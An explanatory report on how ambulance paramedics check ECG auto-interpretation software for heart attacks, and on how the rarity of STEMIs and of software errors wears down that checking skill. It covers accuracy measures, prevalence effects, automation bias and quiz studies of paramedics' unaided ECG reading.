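# Can paramedics keep the skill to check AI tools for conditions they rarely see?

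## What is a paramedic asked to check?

Ambulance crews carry monitors that record a 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), which shows the heart's electrical activity in twelve views taken with ten electrodes on the skin. Software in the monitor prints a diagnosis, called the auto-interpretation, beside the tracing. Its most urgent finding is ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack usually caused by a fully blocked artery. The software sometimes misses a STEMI or reports one that is not there, so manufacturers describe its output as advice and expect a trained person to read the tracing and accept or overrule the diagnosis. In an ambulance, that person is usually the paramedic.

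Software of this kind is an AI tool in the broad sense, which includes both programs that apply fixed rules and programs that have learned from examples. Headsets that read brain signals also raise the question of who checks the output. An automated defibrillator, however, analyzes the heart rhythm without requiring its user to interpret it too.

### A chest-pain call

Suppose a crew reaches a 58-year-old man with chest pain at home. The paramedic sticks six electrodes across his chest and one near each wrist and ankle, ideally while he lies still with his head and torso raised. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examined this task in two 2025 reports, both titled *12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services*. The first, on training, describes how often conditions fall short of the ideal because electrodes will not stick to clammy skin, patients are in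 too much pain to keep still, or the ribs that mark the right positions are hard to count. For the second, on the diagnosis of STEMI, investigators also saw crews put the limb electrodes on the torso. That is correct for monitoring heart rhythm, but it changes the shape of the waves in a diagnostic recording. Movement and nearby electrical devices add artefacts, which are marks on the tracing that do not come from the heart.

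Each heartbeat starts as a wave of electrical change that spreads through the muscle and makes it contract. On paper, the wave appears as a small bump for the upper chambers, a tall narrow spike for the main pumping chambers, and a broader bump as the muscle recovers. The stretch between the spike and the last bump is the ST segment, which lies close to the baseline in a healthy heart. When a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart, the full thickness of the muscle beyond the clot runs short of blood. This changes the muscle's electrical behaviour, and the ST segment rises in the leads that face that part of the heart.

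The size of rise that counts depends on the lead and the patient's age and sex. The American guideline on acute coronary syndromes (ACS), which include heart attacks, is the *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (2025). It sets a general threshold of 1 mm, one small square on the paper, in at least two neighbouring leads. In V2 and V3, two leads at the front of the chest, the threshold is 2 mm for men of 40 and over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women.

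These thresholds are an imperfect sign of a blocked artery. Inflammation around the heart, thickened heart muscle and several other conditions also move the ST segment. An artery can also close without producing the required rise. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (Kim, Gala and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of patients with a blocked artery but no ST elevation at about 30%. The term occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) covers every heart attack from a blocked artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria. In a US registry cited by the ACC/AHA guideline, 11% of patients who turned out to have a STEMI had a first ECG that did not show it, which is why crews should repeat the recording if the pain persists.

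The monitor now prints its statement. ZOLL's *Inovise 12L Interpretive Algorithm Physician's Guide* (2019) describes one widely documented system, which prints the heart rate, the duration of each part of the beat and the ST deviation in every lead in millimetres. If the software finds a STEMI, it also prints that word between rows of asterisks. Other statements are vaguer, such as an infarct that is "possibly acute", and HSSIB found one manufacturer's guide with 12 pages of them. The paramedic reads the tracing on paper, because the monitor's screen is too small for accurate measurement, and compares it with the man's symptoms and medical history.

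The crew then chooses a hospital. A patient with a STEMI should go to a centre that performs primary percutaneous coronary intervention (PPCI), in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery in the groin or arm, inflates a balloon at the blockage and leaves a stent to hold the artery open. The nearest emergency department may not be able to do this. The ACC/AHA guideline allows 10 minutes from first medical contact to record and read the ECG, and sets a goal of 90 minutes to the first device in the artery. Each 30 minutes of delay raises the relative risk of death within a year by 7.5%, so a 10% risk would become 10.75%. The increase is modest, but a misread ECG can delay treatment by much more than half an hour. In one English case in HSSIB's first report, the ECG that pointed to a STEMI came two hours after the patient had reached an emergency department. The opposite mistake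 is a false activation, which calls out the hospital's heart attack team, often from home at night, for a patient who does not need it.

### How the software reaches its statement

Computer programs have read ECGs since the 1950s, at first entirely by fixed rules, and rule-based programs still run on ambulance monitors. One manufacturer told HSSIB that its algorithm was about 40 years old and that it knew of no updates. A note on HeartStart ambulance monitors (Philips, 2019) describes software that measures the tracing and generates statements from the measurements. According to a fuller Philips guide, the program checks the signal quality in each lead, locates the parts of the waveform, measures them, and then uses the measurements and the patient's age and sex to select statements from a stored list.

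People wrote the software's rules, so a paramedic can follow them. The ZOLL guide gives the criteria and rationale for its statements about heart attacks, and the printed ST measurements let a paramedic check with a ruler whether the software measured lead V2 correctly. HSSIB found that some printouts omit these measurements, which leaves crews to count squares. Even a correct measurement doesn't show that the input was right, because the software applies its rules as usual when a misplaced electrode gives a clean signal or when the age or sex is wrong. If crews skip the age and sex fields, which takes one button press on some monitors, the software assumes a man of 45 or 50. By the guideline's thresholds, 1.8 mm of elevation in V2 and V3 meets the criteria for STEMI in a woman but not under the default male profile.

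Developers build a neural network differently, by giving it a large collection of tracings, each with a label such as "blocked artery" or "no blocked artery", ideally taken from an X-ray examination of the arteries. The network produces an answer for each tracing, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, to bring the answers closer to the labels. Nobody specifies which part of the wave to measure. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, explain that such models can pick up faint patterns spread over several leads, including some that clinicians do not see. One network in their review identified patients whose hearts pumped weakly, using tracings from which a human reader cannot tell this. Its sensitivity was 86.3% and its specificity was 85.7% (measures explained below).

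A person cannot check an output of that sort in the ordinary way, because there is no unaided reading (an interpretation made without seeing the AI tool's output) to compare it with. Someone has to confirm it with another test, such as an ultrasound scan. Blocked arteries seem easier to check. Kim and colleagues describe a network built to detect OMI and tested on 2,222 patients. It caught 80.6% of the blocked arteries, against 32.5% for the STEMI criteria, with somewhat more false alarms. ECG experts were almost exactly as accurate as the network, so specialists could see the signs, but paramedics might not. The network's accuracy on ordinary ambulance calls could well be lower, because the test patients came from databases in which blocked arteries were common and the study's lead author co-founded the company behind the model.

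A network cannot print a rule to justify its answer because it has none that a person could read. The usual substitute is a heat map, which colours the stretches of the tracing that most influenced the output. *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* marks these areas in red and yellow. The highlighted areas can be surprising. Kim and colleagues report that one network, when it identified STEMI, concentrated on the downward slope at the end of the last bump instead of the ST segment. A heat map shows a paramedic where to look, but not what about that stretch mattered or whether the network had responded to a heart attack or an artefact.

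Explanations may also persuade without informing. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 British doctors about ECG software. The doctors liked coloured highlights, and one said that a highlight "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". It would add weight to a wrong conclusion too. Another doctor wanted to know less about the software's reasoning in clinical practice because they were already overwhelmed. None of the 23 was a paramedic, but paramedics in an ambulance are about as short of time.

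### Four measures of accuracy

Four numbers describe how well a tool or a reader performs. The table uses invented round figures for 1,000 patients, with error rates within the ranges manufacturers publish.

| | STEMI | No STEMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software prints "STEMI" | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Software does not | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the condition, here 20 of 1,000 (2%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 18 of 20 (90%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the software clears, here 931 of 980 (95%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here only 18 of 67 (27%).

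That last figure surprises many people, since a tool that is right at least 90% of the time in both groups is still wrong in nearly three alarms out of four. Healthy patients so outnumber the sick that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. If the prevalence were 20%, the same software would produce 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 82%.

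Published figures for sensitivity and specificity vary widely. Manufacturers' figures that HSSIB reviewed ranged from 77% to 92.8% for sensitivity and from 94% to 100% for specificity, while Kim and colleagues report lower minimums of 62% and 89%. Sensitivity can be much lower than average on borderline tracings, where the ST segment is abnormal but below the thresholds; one algorithm's fell to between 37% and 47%. Crews told HSSIB that obvious STEMIs were easy to read but less obvious ones were not, so they most needed help with the kind of tracing on which the software was weakest.

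### What a working check requires

Manufacturers assume in their manuals that a person will check the tool's output. ZOLL calls its statements "no substitute for the qualified judgment of a properly trained, supervised clinician". HSSIB reports that other manufacturers ask for review by a "physician" or "doctor", who is rarely on board the ambulance. Kim and colleagues recount that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, once stopped paying doctors to re-read ECGs that a computer had already interpreted, but quickly reversed the decision.

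To catch the software's errors, a paramedic must be able to read the signal unaided, notice when that reading disagrees with the software's output, have grounds for deciding which is right, have time to decide, and be free to act on the decision.

A paramedic who cannot read the tracing can only agree with the software or guess. To notice a disagreement, a paramedic has to look at both the tracing and the printed statement, and compare the statement with their own opinion. Many English crews told HSSIB that they used auto-interpretation as a back-up to their own decision, which fits this requirement. Others had learned in training not to read the statement at all. A crew that ignores either the statement or the tracing will miss a disagreement between them.

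A paramedic who sees that the tool's reading differs from their own still has to decide which is wrong, and grounds for that decision are harder to find. One junior doctor told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues about being terrified when a monitor printed "STEMI" over a tracing in which the doctor could not see one. A paramedic can look for artefacts, check the electrodes and the age and sex entered, measure the ST segment again, or repeat the recording. If the tool is a neural network that responds to something other than the ST segment, measuring the segment again proves little, and the paramedic may have to rely on the tool's general track record or a colleague's opinion.

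All this has to fit into the 10 minutes that the American guideline allows, alongside pain relief, questions and getting the patient down the stairs. Asking someone else takes time too. Kim and colleagues report that when an ambulance service tried a neural network for STEMI, the software took 37 seconds on average to respond and physicians took 113, with some replies taking almost 10 minutes.

A paramedic's freedom to act depends partly on the hospital. Some cardiologists told HSSIB that they would accept a patient whose tracing was likely to reach the threshold on the way, while others accepted only patients whose tracing already met it. A paramedic who correctly suspects a heart attack that the software has missed may therefore be unable to get the patient into the right hospital.

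### How a check fails

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use, with or without AI. English paramedics told HSSIB that they typically record an ECG on every shift but get little regular exposure to complex tracings, so a paramedic might still place the electrodes quickly but become less sure about a subtle STEMI. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because an AI tool has taken over part of the task. A paramedic who has relied on the ECG machine's printed interpretation for years and stopped measuring the ST segment may struggle when the software is switched off. The two look alike, and telling them apart requires a comparison with similar paramedics who work without the tool.

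Automation bias means following a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a crew might call out the heart attack team because the ECG machine printed "STEMI", although the tracing plainly shows that the patient was shivering. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable and the person using it is busy with other tasks. After seeing several hundred correct "normal ECG" statements, a paramedic with a vomiting patient may glance at the words and put the strip away without checking the tracing.

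Under-reliance means dismissing correct machine output. HSSIB found that most crews did not trust automatic ECG interpretation. Its report describes a 29-year-old woman whose ECG the software had flagged as a probable heart attack. Her crew then judged the ECG normal, and she died later that day.

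## How rarely does a paramedic meet the condition, or an error by the machine?

Paramedics record ECGs on most shifts, but they see a STEMI only a few times a year, and one that the software has missed perhaps once in two to four years. Nearly all of the tracings show no heart attack, so paramedics who use the monitor every day may be less practised at checking it than they seem.

### How often the conditions turn up

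One English ambulance trust told HSSIB that it records about 19,000 ECGs a month, one for every four patients. The guidelines for UK crews contain over 40 entries under which an ECG may be appropriate, so a high volume is expected. Los Angeles has a similar ratio. According to *Causes of Prehospital Misinterpretations of ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2016), the city's fire department takes over 200,000 people to hospital a year, and it recorded 48,551 cases with an ECG in the year to June 2012.

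HSSIB found no UK data on how often a paramedic records an ECG, and there seems to be no published count of STEMIs per paramedic. As a rough estimate, a paramedic who works 200 shifts a year, sees five patients a shift and records an ECG for one in four of them will record 250 a year. In a Los Angeles study of ECGs from 44,611 patients, 655 patients had a STEMI or an equivalent emergency, which is 1.5%, or one in 68. At that rate, 250 recordings would include three or four STEMIs. *Prehospital Acute ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction Identification in San Diego* (Coffey, Serra and colleagues, 2018) describes a service with more than 1,300 ECGs a month and 84 to 98 confirmed STEMIs per half-year among those the software flagged, so a rate slightly over 1% is plausible there. A service that recorded ECGs only for patients with chest pain would see a higher share. Because two people usually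 share an ambulance, a given paramedic may read the ECGs for even fewer STEMIs than these rates suggest.

Headsets that record brain signals are meant to detect a large vessel occlusion, a clot in one of the main arteries of the brain, which a specialist can pull out through a thin tube if the ambulance goes to the right hospital. *Machine learning versus conventional methods for prehospital detection of stroke* (Garcia, Dekker and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,320 patients for whom Dutch crews had raised a stroke alert. Only 295 (9%) had a large vessel occlusion at the front of the brain, and about a third had not had a stroke at all. Van Stigt, Groenendijk and colleagues (2023) found a lower share, 15 of 311 (5%), in their Dutch study, *Prehospital Detection of Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke With EEG*, perhaps partly because they counted fewer branches of the arteries.

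Neither study gives a figure per paramedic, so this is again an estimate. *Machine learning models powered by emergency medical services data enhance stroke triage* reports strokes in 161 of 8,221 American ambulance encounters, or 2%. At that rate, a paramedic who sees 1,000 patients a year would see about 20 strokes. Among the Dutch patients who had a stroke or a brief "mini-stroke", 13% had a large vessel occlusion, which suggests the paramedic would see two or three of these a year. The estimate combines data from two countries with different definitions of stroke, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

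Cardiac arrest is the exception, because researchers have counted how many cases each paramedic attends. An automated defibrillator leaves the paramedic less to check, but the counts show how seldom each paramedic sees a rare emergency. Dyson, Bray and colleagues (2015), in *Paramedic exposure to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest is rare and declining in Victoria*, linked the Australian state's cardiac arrest registry to the employment records of 5,673 paramedics for 2003 to 2012. They counted every attempted resuscitation that each paramedic attended. The typical paramedic attended 1.4 a year, and the middle half of the workforce attended between none and three. The average time between cases was 163 days, but the wait for a case involving a child was up to 12.5 years. Part-time staff, rural staff and those with lower qualifications saw fewer cases.

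The average per paramedic also fell, from 2.8 resuscitations a year in 2003 to 2.1 in 2012, although the state's total rose. *Out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests in Victoria, 2003–2022* gives 3,543 attempts for 2003–04, 4,048 for 2011–12 and 5,519 for 2021–22. Presumably the workforce grew faster than the caseload. Hiring more paramedics should help patients who are waiting for an ambulance, but it leaves each paramedic with fewer rare cases.

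British figures are patchier. *A pilot study evaluating the use of ABCD2 score in pre-hospital assessment* cites a UK trial in which a paramedic met about one cardiac arrest patient a year. Gardiner, Eli and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating grey areas*, interviewed 31 UK paramedics, who reported attending from one or two arrests a year to several a week. The upper end probably overstates normal experience, because the researchers recruited people who had attended an arrest in the previous fortnight, which favours those who attend many. Solo responders and senior paramedics reported the most.

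Managers can change these numbers by choosing whom to send. In Bristol, 22 paramedics volunteered for a team that joined ordinary crews at cardiac arrests. *The Cardiac Arrest Support Tier* (Metcalf, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) reports a median of 15.5 arrests per team member in the first year, about ten times the Victorian figure. *An exploration of UK paramedics’ experiences of cardiopulmonary resuscitation-induced consciousness* reports that dedicated teams in Yorkshire attended between 3.5 and 11.5 a year. The extra cases may matter for patients as well as for paramedics' confidence. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Advanced Technology Clinical Simulation Manikins* (Zucca, Bryant and colleagues, 2024) cites research that links a paramedic's recent resuscitations to patient survival.

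### How often the machine is wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that a paramedic records 250 ECGs a year, that five of the patients have a STEMI, and that the software is as accurate as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients (sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%). On average, the software flags 4.5 of the five STEMIs each year and misses one every two years. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 245 other patients, or about 12 a year. The paramedic therefore sees nearly 17 alarms a year, and again only 27% of them are true.

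If the specificity rises to 99%, the false alarms fall to between two and three a year and 65% of alarms are true, but the number of misses doesn't change. A paramedic who met three STEMIs a month would see 3.6 machine misses a year, enough to learn something from. But at the Los Angeles rate of one STEMI in 68 recordings, meeting that many STEMIs would take about 2,450 ECGs a year, or 12 on every shift, which is far more than ordinary ambulance work involves.

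| Yearly figures for one paramedic | STEMIs | Missed by software | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ECGs, specificity 95% | 5 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 27% |
| 250 ECGs, specificity 99% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 65% |
| 250 ECGs, three STEMIs a month, specificity 95% | 36 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 75% |
| 250 ECGs at the rates found in Los Angeles | 3.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 51% |

The last row comes from real recordings. Los Angeles paramedics used the monitor's printed statement to identify a possible STEMI and judged the quality of the tracing themselves. The researchers compared the software's statement for each of the 44,611 patients with what hospitals later reported. They counted 711 false alarms, then reviewed the tracings and decided that 126 of them justified an emergency examination of the arteries. That left 585 false alarms, 608 true alarms and 47 misses, for a sensitivity of 92.8%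 and a specificity of 98.7%. A paramedic who takes 250 recordings a year would meet a false alarm every three or four months and a miss about once every four years.

Even that may overstate how reliable the software was. If it found no STEMI and the patient was not in the regional heart attack registry, the researchers counted the software as correct, so a STEMI that the hospital also missed would have been counted as a correct result. They excluded 1,046 patients because the monitor had withheld its interpretation, usually a sign of a poor recording. They also looked only for STEMI and a few equivalents, so counting every blocked artery would have found more misses.

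The misses were also hard to catch. In 40% of them the ST segment had risen, but by less than the software's threshold, so a paramedic who measured it might well have agreed with the software. In another 15% a tall wave after the ST segment had put the tracing outside the software's criteria. A paramedic had a better chance of catching the false alarms. Artefact caused 20% of them, and it often shows on the paper. Another 16% came from early repolarisation, a harmless pattern in which the ST segment sits high, which is easier than artefact to confuse with a heart attack.

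Sometimes it is unclear whether the software has made an error. Three cardiologists independently read 437 Los Angeles tracings that the registry had not settled, and all three agreed on only 265 (61%). These were difficult cases, so the figure is a poor guide to how cardiologists read tracings in general, but a paramedic who disputes a borderline printout may never learn for certain who was right.

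A change of equipment or software can make what a paramedic has learned about the machine's errors out of date. San Diego replaced all 110 of its monitors in December 2010, and the share of STEMI alarms that were true soon fell from 70% to 37%. The most common cause of false alarms was right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal that changes the shape of the main spike on the ECG. It accounted for 57 of the 150 false alarms in one six-month period. The manufacturer revised the software in July 2012. In the next six months there were 40 false alarms, only three of which involved right bundle branch block, and early repolarisation had become the main cause. Paramedics who had learned to distrust the alarm in patients with bundle branch block now had to learn to distrust it in patients with early repolarisation. Coffey and colleagues could not tell whether the revision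 had also led to more missed STEMIs. They asked the hospitals to report any, and none did, but this probably reflects weak reporting more than an absence of misses.

There is much less evidence on brain signals. In the study by van Stigt and colleagues, ambulance staff with an hour's training used a cap with eight electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). A neural network removed the artefacts, and formulas then produced measures such as the difference between the two sides of the brain. The best measure had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%, and 24% of its alarms would have been true (four true and 13 false). The sensitivity is based on five patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. The measure that the researchers had chosen in advance had a sensitivity of 50%, and 9% of its alarms would have been true.

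A larger problem was that nearly a third of the 311 recordings were unusable, including those from nine of the 15 patients with a large vessel occlusion. In those nine cases, the paramedic would have had to notice that the tool could not give a useful result. The 15 strokes came from two years of work by two ambulance services, so few crew members can have seen more than one.

### Why paramedics cannot see their own decline

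Machine errors are too rare for a paramedic to judge their own skill by them, and five real STEMIs a year are also too few. A reader who recognises 90% of STEMIs has a 59% chance of getting all five right (0.9⁵), so about two in five such readers will miss at least one during the year. A reader whose skill has slipped to 70% still has a 17% chance, or about one in six, of getting all five right.

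Waiting for more cases would make weaker paramedics easier to identify, but a paramedic would take four years to see 20 STEMIs. If a supervisor then flagged anyone who had missed five or more, the rule would have about a 4% chance of wrongly flagging a paramedic who recognises 90% of STEMIs, and about a 76% chance of flagging one who recognises 70%. By then the weaker paramedic would have missed six STEMIs on average, and the skill being measured would probably have changed.

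These calculations assume that paramedics hear about every miss. HSSIB found that hospitals gave crews little feedback on their ECG readings, although some had agreed to share data on patients' diagnoses and outcomes. A crew that judges a tracing normal and hears nothing more has no reason to think the judgement was wrong. If a paramedic who recognises 70% of STEMIs and sees five a year learns of only half the misses, the chance of a year with no known mistakes rises from 17% to 44%. Paramedics can therefore stay confident after losing much of their skill. Software can also seem more reliable than it is, because with 90% sensitivity it has a 59% chance of detecting all five STEMIs in a year.

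### How rarity changes what people see

The calculations so far treat a reader's sensitivity as fixed. But psychologists have found a "prevalence effect", in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are just as able to recognise one.

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, a task modelled loosely on the X-ray screening of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers got used to answering "no" and stopped searching too soon.

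Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many of these misses were keypress mistakes by people who had got used to pressing the same key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely went away. Wolfe and colleagues then gave volunteers the same option in a harder search, more like real luggage screening, and the effect remained. The harder search is probably the better guide to paramedics' work, because they can look at a paper tracing twice and keypress mistakes matter little.

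Tests with professionals also suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. No patient's care depended on the special session, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the same year, another team led by Wolfe tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who also found more of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. The screeners still did better for a while after a period of frequent threats, which is one reason to mix test cases into routine work.

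In an earlier experiment, in 2003, David Gur and colleagues had 14 readers examine chest X-rays at prevalences between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. But they measured accuracy by how well readers ranked abnormal images above normal ones, which does not change if a reader merely becomes more reluctant to say "yes". The seemingly contradictory results are compatible if rarity changes how much evidence readers demand but not how well they can tell the images apart.

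Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on paramedics who read ECGs. The effect could be weaker for them because an ECG has twelve views in fixed places, which leaves less to search, and because a written threshold limits the reader's discretion when the rise is clear. The mammogram study is closer to ambulance work than the laboratory searches are, because its readers were experienced and its rare cases arrived over months. Paramedics are probably not immune, but the size of the effect on them is unknown.

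### How much evidence should a paramedic demand?

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows why rarity should make a sensible reader more cautious about saying "yes". It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a tracing like this one is in a patient with a STEMI than in a patient without. If p is the prevalence, the odds of a STEMI before anyone looks at the tracing are p to (1 − p). Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. Calling a STEMI is worthwhile when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to say "yes" when

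likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

For p = 0.02 the first term is 0.98/0.02, or 49. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the paramedic should call a STEMI only if the tracing is at least 49 times as probable with one as without. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 4.9. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1, and any evidence favouring a STEMI is enough. The alarm in the worked example goes off for 90% of STEMIs and 5% of other tracings, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 18. On its own, it therefore justifies calling out the heart attack team if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad.

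The next table applies the rule to a reader who can achieve 90% sensitivity with 95% specificity. It assumes the textbook model, in which the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for patients with a STEMI and another of equal width for patients without one. The reader's ability is the same in every row.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
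|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 2% | equal | 49 | 55% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 10 times | 0.1 | 99% | 75% |
| 2% | 10 times | 4.9 | 82% | 98% |

If a missed STEMI and a false alarm are treated as equally bad, moving from a classroom where half the tracings show a STEMI to an ambulance where one in 50 does would cut the reader's sensitivity from 93% to 55%, with no loss of skill. A high score in the classroom can therefore be a poor guide to performance on the road. The table also shows that part of the prevalence effect is reasonable, because a paramedic who called STEMIs as freely in the ambulance as in the classroom would call out many heart attack teams for nothing. This becomes a problem when the reader weighs the two errors differently from how the service intends, or underestimates how likely a STEMI is in the patient at hand.

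Something like the latter may have happened to the crew who judged the 29-year-old woman's ECG normal despite the software's warning. Both crew members had over eight years' experience. According to the ambulance trust's report, as HSSIB retells it, her age and how well she looked reassured them. Heart attacks are rare at 29. If a crew puts the probability at one in 500, and a missed heart attack and a false alarm count equally, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of 499, which even a fairly striking tracing may not reach. But her chest and arm pain and the software's warning should both have raised the probability.

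The software's answer also changes the prevalence. In the example of 1,000 patients, two of the 933 whom the software clears have a STEMI, so a paramedic checking those tracings is looking for a condition that occurs once in 467 cases instead of once in 50. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, overruling "no STEMI" requires a likelihood ratio of about 47. The reader in the table would then catch 56% of the STEMIs the software missed, compared with 82% when reading without it. The 56% is optimistic because it assumes that the paramedic and the software find different tracings difficult. Many of the Los Angeles misses were borderline tracings, which are likely to be hard for both.

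The prevalence effect doesn't depend on how long the paramedic has been watching. People often confuse it with vigilance decrement, which is a fall in detection during a long, unbroken watch. Norman Mackworth demonstrated vigilance decrement in the 1940s by having volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance levelled off. A rest or a change of task can restore vigilance, but it doesn't remove the prevalence effect, because STEMIs remain just as rare.

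The prevalence effect fits ambulance work much better than vigilance decrement does. A paramedic reads an ECG in a few minutes, because a patient has symptoms, and can miss a rare STEMI even on the first call of the day, while fresh and paying full attention. Vigilance decrement matters on a long transfer between hospitals, when someone has to watch a monitor for an hour or more in case the heart rhythm changes.

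## How well do paramedics read these signals unaided, and how fast does the skill fade?

The worked examples so far assumed a reader who recognises 90% of STEMIs. In tests of ambulance staff, the share has ranged from about 40% to almost 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers ran the tests. It is harder to say how fast the skill fades, because few researchers have tested the same paramedics twice.

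Nearly all of this evidence concerns ECGs. In the Dutch study of brain signals by van Stigt and colleagues, software read the signals, so the crews had no unaided reading skill that could be measured or could fade.

### Scores on quizzes

Mencl and colleagues gave 472 paramedics in Ohio ten ECG tracings, three of which showed a STEMI. The paramedics recognised 75% of the STEMIs, according to Gerhard, Treusch and colleagues in *EKG-Beurteilung im Rettungs- und Notarztdienst in Deutschland* (2025). Of the paramedics, 96% recognised the inferior infarction (in the bottom wall of the heart), 78% the anterior one (in the front wall) and only 51% the lateral one (in the side wall).

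Only 39% of paramedics recognised all three infarctions, almost exactly the 38% expected if success on one tracing were unrelated to success on the others (0.96 × 0.78 × 0.51). A small group of poor readers therefore can't account for the misses. Paramedics who recognised both the inferior and the anterior infarction still missed the lateral one about half the time, like everyone else. A supervisor who sees a paramedic handle an inferior STEMI well thus learns little about how that paramedic would handle a lateral one.

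Two of the other seven tracings were normal, and almost all the paramedics read them correctly. The remaining five produced many false alarms. They showed mimics, which are conditions such as thickened heart muscle, a pacemaker rhythm or a bundle branch block that can distort the ST segment without a heart attack. Only 37% of the paramedics recognized that the tracing with thickened heart muscle was not a STEMI. Specificity for the whole quiz was 53%, and 3% of the paramedics read all ten tracings correctly.

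The specificity of 53%, which would be far too low in practice, mostly reflects the choice of tracings. The published figures imply that the paramedics were right about 98% of the time on the normal tracings and 35% of the time on the mimics. If mimics made up one in ten of the tracings without a STEMI, instead of five in seven, the same paramedics would have a specificity of about 92%. They did misread most of the mimics, but this weakness would matter less often in practice than the quiz result suggests.

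Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018) appraises a smaller quiz from Connecticut with much better scores. In it, 103 paramedics read five ECGs, each with a written case, with a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 85.4%. They had advantages that paramedics elsewhere may lack, since all had heard a one-hour refresher lecture on STEMI about four months earlier and the researchers excluded anyone who worked less than one shift a month.

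Gerhard and colleagues' own survey, run online in early 2023, was broader. It asked German paramedics and emergency physicians, who join ambulance crews on some calls, to identify nine tracings. Among the 677 people who answered all nine, paramedics got 61.4% right and physicians 76.5%. Only one tracing showed a STEMI, an easy inferior one, which 78.1% of paramedics and 86.7% of physicians recognised. After correction for the number of comparisons, that gap could have been due to chance. The physicians' lead came mostly from other tracings, such as a pacemaker rhythm, which 59.8% of physicians but only 26.9% of paramedics identified. Someone who doesn't recognise a pacemaker rhythm would find it hard to tell whether the software has mistaken it for a heart attack.

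The German figures may overstate how well paramedics in general read ECGs. The researchers recruited through social media, so people interested in ECGs were more likely to take part, and participants could look up the answers. Over a quarter of those who judged the first tracing did not complete the set.

Scores were lower in *Electrocardiographic interpretation by emergency medical services professionals in Saudi Arabia* (Alalwan, Alshammari and colleagues, 2023), which tested 231 ambulance staff with 12 questions. The average score was 43.3%, and 41.1% of participants recognised a heart attack. Paramedics with a bachelor's or master's degree averaged 65.4%, against 25.2% for those with a shorter associate degree. Each question had four possible answers, so the associate-degree group did no better than guessing and may have had little skill to lose.

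Rahimpour, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Electrocardiogram interpretation competency among emergency nurses and emergency medical service (EMS) personnel*, used a version of the same questionnaire in northwest Iran, this time under supervision. The 65 ambulance staff averaged 4.87 out of 10, and the 105 hospital emergency nurses averaged 6.65. Only three of the ambulance staff reached 7.5, the score the questionnaire's designers consider acceptable. Workplace type and attitudes to the task seem to explain much of the difference between the groups, because it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for them. Ambulance staff who saw ECG reading as part of their job did better than those who did not, and 83% said that the doctor interpreted the ECG.

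*Assessment of Electrocardiogram (ECG) Interpretation Proficiency Among Paramedics* (Vishnupriya, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports a seemingly better result, an average of 11.86 out of 15, but it is a poor guide to ambulance crews. Its 90 participants were students, interns and staff at one teaching hospital in India, and they included emergency nurses. Many of the questions were also basic. Almost everyone (98.9%) identified a normal rhythm, while 51.1% recognised subtle changes around the ST segment. The lowest score was for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, which only 27.8% identified. Among third-year students 63.2% identified it, compared with 3.2% of qualified staff, or one of 31. The staff score is far below what guessing would produce, which suggests that something about the question misled experienced people, so it is weak evidence that they had lost the skill.

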